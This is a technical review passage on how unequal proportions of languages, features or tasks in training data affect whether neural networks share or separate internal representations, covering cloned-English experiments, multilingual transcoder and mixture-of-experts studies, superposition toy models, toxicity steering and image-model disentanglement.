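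## Languages in unequal proportions: sharing instead of separation

Languages appear in very unequal amounts in ordinary training text. Controlled experiments have found that such imbalance leads either to more sharing between languages or to no clear effect. If imbalance favoured separation in general, a model trained mostly on English should handle its other languages in separate circuits. A network can reuse much more between languages than between the steps of a calculation, because most of what it learns about the grammar and content of one language also helps with another.

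### English and a copy of English

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the differences between languages by cloning English. They duplicated a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, giving every token a twin with a different number. For example, "cat" might be token 81 in one clone and token 16,081 in the other. The clones have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies, but nothing in the input marks two tokens as twins. Each passage of training text appeared in only one clone, chosen at random, so the network never saw a translation.

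The main model was a 12-layer transformer with 85 million weights, not counting its token vectors. It trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, split between the clones at either 50:50 or 90:10 throughout training.

The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. From this they calculated

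token efficiency = tokens a one-language model would need to do equally well / tokens the model saw in that language

An efficiency above 1 means that training on the other clone helped, and one below 1 means that it got in the way.

| Mixture | Perplexity, common clone | Perplexity, rarer clone | Efficiency, common clone | Efficiency, rarer clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
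| 90:10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

With the even mixture, the clones interfered with each other. Two separate models, each trained on half the data, would have done better, with a perplexity of 25.3. With the uneven mixture, the model saw only 120 million tokens of the rarer clone but did as well on it as an English-only model trained on about 250 million tokens.

The rarer clone still had a higher perplexity at 90:10 than at 50:50, where it had five times as much data. In this experiment, skew made each of the rarer clone's tokens more useful, but not enough to make up for having fewer of them. The result was stronger with ten clones. When one clone made up half the data and the other nine shared the rest, the model reached a perplexity of 33.4 on a rarer clone after about 67 million tokens. When all ten had equal shares, it reached only 35.7 after 120 million.

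Even the equal ten-way mixture had an efficiency of about 1.7, so sharing doesn't require imbalance. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a network of limited size has no room for ten separate versions of English and so has to reuse its circuits.

They also looked for sharing inside the two-clone models. The average cosine between the vectors of twin tokens was 0.02 after balanced training and 0.28 after imbalanced training. (The main text gives 0.28 for the 90:10 mixture, but an appendix gives it for 95:5.) Common words were better aligned than rare ones. Word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors without shared layers, showed no such effect, which suggests that the alignment depends on the layers the clones share.

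Gradients provide more direct evidence. The researchers gave a trained model the same text in each clone and compared the weight changes each version would cause. The average cosine similarity between these changes was 0.07 after even training and 0.53 after 90:10 training. In the unevenly trained model, learning from one clone would therefore move the weights partly in the same direction as learning from the other.

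The activity inside the layers also became more similar. In layer 10, the cosine similarity between the two versions of a text rose from 0.46 to 0.90. In layer 4 it was already 0.88 after training on equal proportions, but some of that similarity may come from activity common to all text, which inflates any measurement of this kind.

None of these measurements is an ablation, so they don't establish that damaging one clone's circuits would also disable the other. A fine-tuning test comes closer to showing shared function. The researchers fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks in the common clone only, then tested them in the rarer one. Models trained on more uneven mixtures did better, so more of what they learned in the common clone carried over to the rarer one.

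### More data, larger models and a reversed mixture

The advantage of imbalance grew with training. With 2.4 billion tokens, the rarer clone's efficiency at 90:10 rose above 3, while the efficiency of the even mixture fell to 0.73. With 4.8 billion tokens, the 90:10 model had lower perplexity on both clones than the 50:50 model. A larger model with about 300 million weights also did better on both clones with the uneven mixture.

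These mixtures all stayed constant during training. To test whether order matters, Schäfer and colleagues trained models at 90:10 for the first half of training and 10:90 for the second, so both clones had the same total amount of data. The table shows the perplexities.

| Training tokens | Even mixture, either clone | Reversed mixture, clone common at first | Reversed mixture, clone common later |
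|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 26.1 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 23.3 | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| 3.6 billion | 22.2 | 21.5 | 19.3 |

With enough training, the reversed mixture improved both clones without changing the amount of data for either. After a complete switch from one clone to the other, the model forgot the first, with perplexity on it exceeding a billion, and did worse on the second than a model trained on that clone alone would have done. As with blocked training, the network seems to need some examples of both languages throughout training.

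More sharing probably explains the reversed mixture's success, but Schäfer and colleagues measured similarity only for the constant mixtures.

### Why clones might merge when copying tasks separate

Uneven training made the clones more alike inside the network, but it separated the two copying tasks. In both experiments, the imbalance leads the network to learn one thing first. Training may then favor reuse when the second task is identical, because that task can use what the network already has, and separation when the two tasks conflict.

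The network has to learn almost nothing new to handle a rare clone. If the vector for token 16,081 moves towards the vector for token 81, the network can apply everything it has learned about cats to the clone. This move lowers the loss, so gradient descent tends to make it. By contrast, a network that has learned to copy the last symbol is almost always wrong on the copy-first task, so it needs something that overrides or bypasses its existing circuit. When the teacher-student networks switched tasks, they similarly reused a unit for an identical task and recruited a new one for an unrelated task.

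When the training data contains equal amounts of both clones, the network learns them at the same time, before it has a finished circuit for either. It may then build two circuits for English, much as the network that had to perform two additions learned two largely separate adders.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. The two experiments also differ in network size and training length, and the clones use separate symbols while the copying tasks share theirs. A proper test would train one kind of network, at the same proportions, on pairs of tasks ranging from identical to conflicting.

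There is evidence that identical content isn't always enough for sharing. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 2 million weights on facts about when and where invented people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages whose only shared words were names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. They tested whether a model could recall a fact in the language in which it hadn't seen that fact.

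All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. To measure sharing, Blum and colleagues divided the similarity of a fact's representations across languages by their similarity within one language. The correlation between this score and accuracy across languages was 0.97. Models that did badly had gone through an early phase in which their activity depended more on the language than on the fact.

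Two properties of the data made this more likely: how easily the model could recognise the language, and how much the language revealed about the answer. To vary the second property, the researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in one of two ways. They either evened out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages, or made each one even more frequent in the language where it was already more common. The models transferred facts least well when the most common cities and years differed between the two languages.

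Blum and colleagues call this dataset "imbalanced", although each language made up half of the original data. The imbalance is in the topics each language covers, and it favours separation. In real text, Spanish is rarer than English and also mentions Spanish cities more often, so the effects of the two imbalances could oppose each other.

The clones had no such difference in content. But the two properties can't explain the result of Schäfer and colleagues by themselves. The clones were equally easy to recognise, and equally alike in content, at 50:50 and at 90:10, so the proportions must have mattered too.

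### English and French

Schäfer and colleagues repeated their experiments with real English and French books. They tested both separate vocabularies and a merged one, in which a word spelled the same in both languages was one token. The table shows the token efficiency of French.

| Mixture of English and French | Separate vocabularies | Merged vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 90:10 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

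The rarer language again benefited from the common one, but much less than the rarer clone did. The pattern was similar when English was the rarer language.

The researchers did not find that imbalance aligned the two languages. They compared each model's activity on 500 passages from European Parliament proceedings with its activity on their translations. The cosines of the 50:50 and 90:10 models differed by at most 0.08 in any layer, and neither model's was consistently higher. For the clones, the difference was at least 0.09 in every layer, and the uneven mixture always had the higher cosine. The researchers also did not find that imbalance aligned the two languages' gradients. With separate vocabularies, the gradients' average cosine was 0.04 after even training and 0.05 after uneven training. With a merged vocabulary, it was 0.17 and 0.14.

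The other benefits also weakened. With longer training, the rarer language's efficiency at 90:10 fell below 1. A mixture that reversed halfway through training did worse on both languages than an even mixture, and more data widened the gap. Larger models still improved the rarer language's efficiency.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that models of this size rely on surface features, which clones have in common but English and French do not. Their results for real languages therefore support neither more sharing nor more separation. These results also cover only one pair of related languages and models with at most about 300 million weights.

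Alignment between languages and the benefit of training on both can vary independently, so the missing alignment does not settle whether the model used the same knowledge for both. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained models with about a billion weights on equal amounts of English and one other language, changing only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers that gave the other language a larger vocabulary made translations much more similar in the early and middle layers. For English and German, the first layer in which at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translation moved from layer 13 to layer 10. But the benefit of training on two languages, measured as the change in loss compared with a one-language model, stayed within half a percentage point of its average.

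Performance alone is also a poor guide to circuits. In *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of dialogue in English and either Spanish or Chinese, at splits from 90:10 to 10:90. The models did about as well in English as models trained on the same amount of English alone, and they did fairly well in a language even when it made up a small share of the data. A network could get these results by sharing circuits between the languages or by keeping two sets that don't interfere.

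### Five languages at four levels of English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to see how the proportions affect a model's internal features. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the data, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so the 20% mixture was even. The researchers trained a 12-layer model and a 4-layer model on each mixture, and another 12-layer model on equal amounts of the other four languages, without English. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

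A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks. It replaces their units with a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language so that the dominant language would not dominate the features.

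They then calculated how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. If A_l is the number of short text samples in language l that activate a feature, the score is

p_l = A_l / (total over all five languages)

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l

score = H / ln 5

Here H is the entropy of the feature's responses, and dividing by ln 5 puts the score between 0 and 1. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. A feature that responds equally to French and German but to no other language scores ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43. The test samples contained equal amounts of each language, so a high share of English in training could not change the score by adding more English to the test samples. The researchers averaged the scores for each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

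In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The middle layers therefore shared features across languages, while the early and late layers were more specific to one language. The pattern was the same with 90% English, 20% English and no English, and in the model without English the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also shared features across languages. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that this sharing is a property of the architecture and doesn't depend on a dominant language.

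The 4-layer models had similar scores in all layers. The researchers suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before the pattern appears. However, the smaller models also trained on different text, translated children's stories, so depth may not be the only reason.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that constant skew generally creates separate circuits. Even when each minority language made up only 2.5% of the data, the middle layers were still multilingual. But the entropy score only measures which languages activate a feature, and not whether the model needs that feature to process them. The transcoders also reproduce the models imperfectly, and the researchers did not systematically test how much the results vary between seeds.

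The paper also reports that the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rises from about 77% in the even mixture to 84% when the mixture is 90% English. This seems to show that more English leads to more sharing, but the figures are hard to interpret because the paper assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. Under this definition, a feature could belong to two languages only if its samples were split exactly in half between them, which should be very rare.

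Skew did affect how well the models could use the shared features in rarer languages. The researchers asked the models to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" in each language and traced which features contributed to the answer. A cluster of features for men and women contributed in most languages, but for Arabic it was missing in the 90% English model and present from the 50% mixture onwards. When a model failed, strengthening this cluster and weakening the features that copied "men" from the prompt produced the right answer.

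The problem with Arabic was therefore its weak connection to a circuit that other languages used, and there was no sign of a separate Arabic circuit. The tokenizer added to the problem by often breaking Arabic words into meaningless fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble.

The late layers did contain features for individual languages, including some active on more than half of a language's tokens. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the model much more likely to answer in the second language, but a fully correct answer usually required further changes. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) similarly found that English has the fewest language-specific units in released models.

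### Removing the experts that a rare language uses

Mixture-of-experts models provide a more direct test of whether imbalanced training data confines a language to particular parts of the network. In these models, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A rare language could in principle end up with its own experts.

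Tarun, Meister and Bosselut (2026), in *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases*, trained such models on a mixture of 86.42% English, 10% Korean, 2.73% Urdu and 0.85% Swahili. The model they used for the removal test had 3 billion weights in total and 128 experts in each layer. The router chose eight experts per layer for each token, and one further expert was active for every token.

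The researchers compared ordinary training with a method that designates certain experts for each language. During training, the method adds a small bonus to the router's scores for those experts, so the router is more likely to choose them. It can still choose others if their scores are high enough. Swahili got four designated experts per layer, or 3.1% of the total, which is nearly four times its share of the data. They removed the bonus before testing.

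They then disabled four experts in every layer. These were the four that Swahili text used most in the ordinary model, and the four assigned to Swahili in the models with designated experts. The table shows how much the loss on each language increased and what share of the expert choices for Swahili text had gone to the disabled experts. If experts were chosen at random, four out of 128 would receive 3.12% of the choices.

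| Disabled experts | Share of Swahili's choices | Swahili | English | Korean | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, four arbitrary | 2.99% | 0.87% | 0.93% | 0.76% | 0.68% |
| Ordinary model, four most used by Swahili | 4.58% | 9.34% | 0.92% | 0.71% | 0.97% |
| Small bonus, four designated | 12.15% | 107.09% | 0.75% | 0.83% | 1.59% |
| Large bonus, phased out late in training, four designated | 26.96% | 128.18% | 0.08% | 0.19% | 0.03% |

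The ordinary model concentrated Swahili slightly in certain experts. Removing the experts most associated with Swahili harmed performance on it about ten times as much as removing arbitrary ones, and hardly affected the other languages. But those experts received less than 5% of the routing choices for Swahili text, and the model could still process Swahili without them. In the model with designated experts, the same kind of damage more than doubled the loss.

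Extreme skew therefore did not confine Swahili to a few experts, even though the model had many to choose from. The skew may not even have caused the slight concentration that did occur. Tarun and colleagues did not run the removal test on a model trained on equal amounts of the four languages, and such a model might also use some experts more than others for each language. The test may also understate the concentration, because it removed the most frequently used experts, which are not necessarily the most important.

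The training method also discouraged concentration through a small penalty for using experts unevenly. Tarun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rare kinds of data did become concentrated, including one where the tokens of a minority modality, such as images or text, collapsed onto a single expert. The outcome may depend on how strongly training encourages even use of experts and how different the rare data is from the rest.

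One experiment tested whether making English less dominant would help the other languages in a larger model trained on eight languages. It cut English from 63% to 45% of the data and kept the amount of every other language the same. The loss rose on all eight languages, by about 2% on average for the seven minority ones. This would make sense if the model had been using what it learned from English to process the other languages, but the cut also reduced total training by a third, which could have raised the loss by itself.

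Separating Swahili more strongly improved performance only modestly. In the 3-billion-weight models, the small bonus lowered the loss on Swahili by 0.40% on average, although it made Swahili far more dependent on its own experts. When the researchers forced each language in the eight-language model to use only its designated experts, the minority languages did no better on average than with ordinary training.

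## Rare content and entangled representations

A network may also represent rare content poorly because it has a limited number of dimensions. When a layer has to store features in superposition, separating the rare ones from the rest does little to reduce the training loss. If this is right, imbalance should entangle rare content, but the uneven copying schedule made the directions for the two tasks nearly perpendicular.

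### Which features get their own direction

The argument comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, and most of its entries are zero in any one example. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative bias b lets it remove small positive interference too. After training, some features had a dimension to themselves, while others shared dimensions. The rest had a direction of length zero, so the network did not store them.

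The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. Suppose that feature 1 is active in a share p₁ of the examples and feature 2 in a share p₂, independently of each other, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network can drop feature 2 and always output its average, or it can store both features in opposite directions, as x₁ − x₂. In the second arrangement, the ReLU removes the interference whenever only one feature is active, so errors occur only when both are. With no bias in the shared arrangement, the average squared errors are

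drop feature 2: p₂/3 − p₂²/4

share the dimension: p₁p₂/3

If each feature is active in 5% of examples, dropping feature 2 gives an error of 0.016, while having the two features share a dimension gives an error of 0.0008. If each is active in 90%, dropping feature 2 gives an error of about 0.10 and sharing gives 0.27. Features can therefore share a dimension with little error if they are seldom active together. Making only feature 2 ten times rarer divides both errors by about ten, so in this case its rarity does not favor dropping it over sharing.

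Rarity matters more when a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature active in 5% of examples, and the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network stopped representing it. The remaining four features then formed two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions.

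In the pentagon, each feature picks up some of its neighbours' activity, which adds error. Two perpendicular pairs avoid this error whenever only one feature is active. Storing the fifth feature therefore adds a small error every time one of the other four is active, however rare the fifth is. The benefit of storing it shrinks as it becomes rarer, so below some frequency the added error outweighs the benefit.

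Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same kind of network with 10,000 features. Narrow networks dropped some features even when all were equally frequent, so dropping features doesn't require imbalance. The width needed to store every feature grew roughly in proportion to

E × ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features, this expression is about 69 with 10 active at once and about 265 with 50. When the frequencies were unequal, the networks stored the most frequent features first, and frequent features received more dimensions and less interference. Storing every feature then required a wider network, although the average loss was lower. Imbalance made the task easier overall while leaving the rare features with less room.

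Rare features don't have to disappear, however. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to control whether similar networks kept them. Strong decay left only the most frequent features. When they reversed the decay to push each feature's vector towards length 1, the networks stored nearly all the features, but the rare ones overlapped more than the frequent ones, which were close to perpendicular. Around m²/2 features were nearly perpendicular, where m is the number of dimensions.

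The output layers of four families of open language models resembled the networks that stored nearly everything. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, m²/2 is about 524,000, far more than a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so such a model may have enough room for rare tokens. Nobody knows how many features more abstract than tokens it also has to store.

### A rare feature in a four-dimensional transformer

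*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of frequency in a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of only four dimensions. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, which choose each symbol according to the one before it. The chains used the same four symbols but moved between them in different ways. Each chain could produce four different sequences, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12.

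They made one chain rare and varied how much data it contributed relative to the others, training ten networks on each dataset. They used linear probes to find a direction of length 1 for each feature, and defined the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

This is the largest absolute cosine between the feature and any other.

With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than the Welch bound:

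√[(N − M)/((N − 1)M)] = √[8/(11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43

Li and colleagues give 0.43 as the minimum average entanglement in their experiment, but 12 directions in four dimensions can't reach it. Liu and colleagues point out that N directions in M dimensions can attain the bound only if N is at most M(M + 1)/2, which is 10 here. Twelve directions can reach 0.5, for example if they are the sums and differences of the six pairs of axes, such as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), scaled to length 1.

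In the trained networks, the features of the two common chains had an average entanglement of around 0.8. The rare chain's features were more entangled because they had less data. Their entanglement fell sharply as their data increased, and it approached the common chains' average when all the chains had nearly equal amounts of data.

Lack of room may not be the whole explanation, because even the common features were far more entangled than they had to be. The 12 features are also closely related. The network can identify a sequence from its chain and starting symbol, so it doesn't need 12 independent directions. Another drawback of the measure is that it counts two features in opposite directions as fully entangled. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, since a feature's opposite can be a feature too. But in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions were often the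 least harmful way for two features to share a dimension.

The experiment also increased the rare chain's share of the data and its number of examples at the same time. The rare features may therefore have been more entangled because the others outnumbered them, or because the network had not finished learning them.

### Toxic text in a language model

Li and colleagues then asked whether a language model would represent toxicity more distinctly if it was trained on more toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, on a mix of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and posts from 4chan, a forum with few restrictions on what users write. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two random seeds for each version. The amount of C4 text stayed constant, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion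 tokens.

To examine the models' internal representations, the researchers trained a linear probe on every attention head to predict whether people had labelled a text as toxic. The 8,960 texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. On average, the probes were more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, apparently in percentage points). That model also had more heads on which the probes were especially accurate.

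Another test used probes trained on the residual stream. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic for the model trained with 4chan text, compared with about 6 for the model trained without it.

They also tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activity of selected heads while the model writes. They steered the 30 best heads at three strengths. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit toxic text. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, and an increase indicates damage to general ability.

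| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan text | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan text | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan text | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan text | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan text | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan text | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan text | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
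| 10% 4chan text | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but steering reduced its toxicity much more. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points, compared with 5 points for the C4-only model. It increased each model's loss by 0.03. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the model with 4chan text scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4-only model scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88.

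Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the level of the model without 4chan text. Adding 4chan text also helped direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Its ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 without 4chan text to 27.45 with 10% and 26.88 with 15%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers benefited much less, with the score falling from 39.27 without 4chan text to 37.62 with 10%.

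### Does the toy experiment explain the language model?

Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity became less entangled in the language model, as the rare sequences did in the toy transformer. But they calculated the entanglement measure only for the toy transformer. In the language model they measured probe accuracy, which can be high even when directions overlap heavily. For example, suppose that toxicity lies along (1, 0) and slang along (0.8, 0.6), so that their cosine is 0.8. If a text has toxicity a and slang b, the activity is

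a × (1, 0) + b × (0.8, 0.6) = (a + 0.8b, 0.6b)

A probe can subtract 4/3 of the second number from the first and recover *a* exactly. But steering along (1, 0) would also affect any later component that reads slang along the slang direction. Higher probe accuracy therefore means that toxicity is easier to read, but not that it can be changed without affecting other features.

The side effects of steering bear more directly on the entanglement argument, but the evidence is mixed. Medium-strength steering increased the loss by 0.12 in the model trained only on C4 and by 0.23 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text. Strong steering increased it by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. If toxicity had become less entangled in the model with 4chan text, the same intervention should have increased its loss less. But the same nominal strength may have changed the two models by different amounts, and the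 model with 4chan text did lose more toxicity for a given increase in loss.

The optimum at 10% toxic data is also hard to explain by entanglement alone. In the toy transformer, the rare features kept becoming less entangled as the data approached parity, whereas steering the language model became less effective long before its training data was half toxic. The researchers compared head probes only at 0% and 25%, so it is unknown whether the representation was best at 10% or whether something else, such as the model's stronger tendency to write toxic text, made steering harder above that level.

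Every model saw the same amount of C4, so a loss of clean data could not have caused any harm, but the models given 4chan text also trained for longer. A control with the same number of extra tokens from C4 would show how much of the improvement came from the additional training. The improvement seems unlikely to have come from better language modelling in general, because the loss on web text was slightly higher with 10% 4chan text. The 4chan posts also added slang and informal writing, which may have helped the model recognise toxicity even if the amount of toxic text had stayed the same. Adding text from a non-toxic forum instead would help test this.

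Even if the interpretation is right, the study doesn't support a benefit from imbalance, because going from no toxic text to 10% makes the data less one-sided. The result suggests that a model needs a reasonable number of examples before it represents a concept well. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern for facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Whether a model represented a relation such as "capital of" linearly, so that a simple mapping leads from France to Paris, was strongly correlated with how often the two terms appeared together in the training text. This held at every stage of training. The finding is about how easily a relation can be read from the model, not how much it overlaps with other relations.

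### Image models and unequal classes

Researchers have studied disentanglement in image models for longer, but with a stricter definition. They usually aim to give each factor of variation, such as an object's identity, size or angle, its own latent variable (one of the numbers from which the model generates an image). Factors represented by perpendicular directions that mix several latent variables don't count as disentangled.

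InfoGAN, a model of this kind, generates images from random noise and a category code, and is trained so that a second network can recover the code from the image. With ten codes, it uses each one for about a tenth of its images. If the training images contain equal numbers of each handwritten digit, each code can come to represent one digit. But if one digit makes up 20% of the images and two others make up 5% each, the codes can match the data only if two codes represent the common digit and one code represents both rare digits.

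Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, tested this on several datasets with unequal classes. They scored how well the codes matched the classes using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the codes carry no information about the classes and 1 if the match is perfect. They compared the original InfoGAN with a version given the true class proportions and a version that learned them. Their full method, Elastic-InfoGAN, learns the proportions and also trains the second network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images.

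| Method | Digits | Faces | Cars | Chairs | Five object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions assumed | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.638 |
| True proportions supplied | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.549 |
| Proportions learned | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.236 | 0.603 |
| Elastic-InfoGAN | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.790 |

Supplying the true proportions made almost no difference for digits and lowered scores for cars, chairs and the five object types, which suggests that the wrong assumption about proportions was not the main problem. The codes often stood for something other than identity, such as a car's angle. The largest improvements came from the extra training on altered images, which discouraged grouping images by such features.

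Ojha and colleagues show sample images in which the original InfoGAN separated the digits well on balanced data, but they report no score for that case, so the size of imbalance's effect is unknown. These results also depend on InfoGAN's built-in assumption that classes are equally common, which a classifier or language model doesn't make.

### Correlation is a different kind of imbalance

Unequal frequency is easy to confuse with correlation, because both leave some combinations rare. Suppose that images show an object that is red or blue and large or small:

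| Dataset | Red, large | Red, small | Blue, large | Blue, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal frequencies, no correlation | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Equal frequencies, strong correlation | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

In the first dataset, red objects are nine times as common as objects of the other colour, and large objects are nine times as common as small ones, but colour and size are independent. In the second, both colours and both sizes are equally common, but colour predicts size 90% of the time.

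In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues used 4,260 models to study the effects of correlated data. Most were variational autoencoders that learned without labels, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement. In each dataset, the researchers correlated one pair of factors and left the others independent. For example, in a dataset of simple 3D shapes, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They then scored how hard it was to separate two factors from the latent variables, where a higher score meant more entanglement.

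| Dataset | Strongest correlation | Medium | Weakest | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: size and angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2D shapes: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm: two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The scores for the other pairs of factors hardly changed. For the 3D shapes, their median was 0.09 at every level of correlation and 0.08 with no correlation. In models trained on the strongest correlation, one latent variable typically increased object size and angle together, and another encoded departures from that pattern.

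The training objective favours this mixture. A variational autoencoder is designed on the assumption that its latent variables are independent. If one variable encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would also generate large objects at small angles, which almost never occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model can match the data exactly only if its representation is entangled.

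A linear version of the model makes the effect of correlation precise. If the latent variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then two factors with correlation ρ must lie along directions whose cosine is −ρ. At a correlation of 0.8 the cosine is −0.8, and rotating the latent variables can't change it. If the factors are uncorrelated the cosine is 0, however unequal their frequencies are. Under these assumptions, correlation entangles factors and unequal frequency by itself does not. (The range theorem blames neither as long as every extreme combination occurs, but it concerns a code that minimises energy and doesn't require independent latent variables.)

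The entangled models still encoded the information. A linear correction of the two mixed variables, using only 100 labelled images, reduced the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even though the pairs preserved the correlation. One model also reconstructed combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. In Saha and colleagues' terms, these factors seem to have been close to linearly modular, although no single latent variable represented either one.

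Correlation can also make overlap useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", had overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the network restore the other. Related words formed clusters in networks with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. A large cosine between two features can therefore come from a real connection in the data, and Li and colleagues' entanglement measure can't distinguish this from interference.

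By contrast, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store features that never occur together in opposite directions. The two-feature calculation explains why, since features that are never active at once can share a dimension without interfering with each other. Features of different tasks often never occur together, whatever the tasks' proportions in the training data, so a network that is short of dimensions can save space by storing them along the same line.

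## When most examples allow a shortcut

Imbalance can also occur within a single task. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, a network has to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. Checking only the largest number is a shortcut that works for a share r of the training examples. The true rule works for all of them, so a network that has learned it doesn't need the shortcut.

Chou and Hoang checked which method a network had learned by testing it on sequences where the shortcut is always wrong. A network that uses the shortcut scores about 0% on this test, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that follows the rule scores 100%. They counted a run as a success if it reached 100% at any point in 15,000 epochs. The table shows the share of successful runs out of 30 seeds for each combination.

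| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Skew therefore helped the two-layer networks and harmed the one-layer ones. At r = 0.9, all the networks first used the shortcut, and almost none of the one-layer networks stopped using it. Many two-layer networks later learned the rule, some after a few hundred epochs and others after more than 10,000.

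With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 networks with two layers and two heads reached 100% at r = 0.9. Fifteen of them later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance, while the other six kept the rule.

Training on balanced data doesn't always fail either. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, all ten networks with two layers and two heads succeeded at every ratio, including r = 0.5. As in the copying experiment, skew helps only when the task is hard to learn from balanced data.

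### Three possible answers

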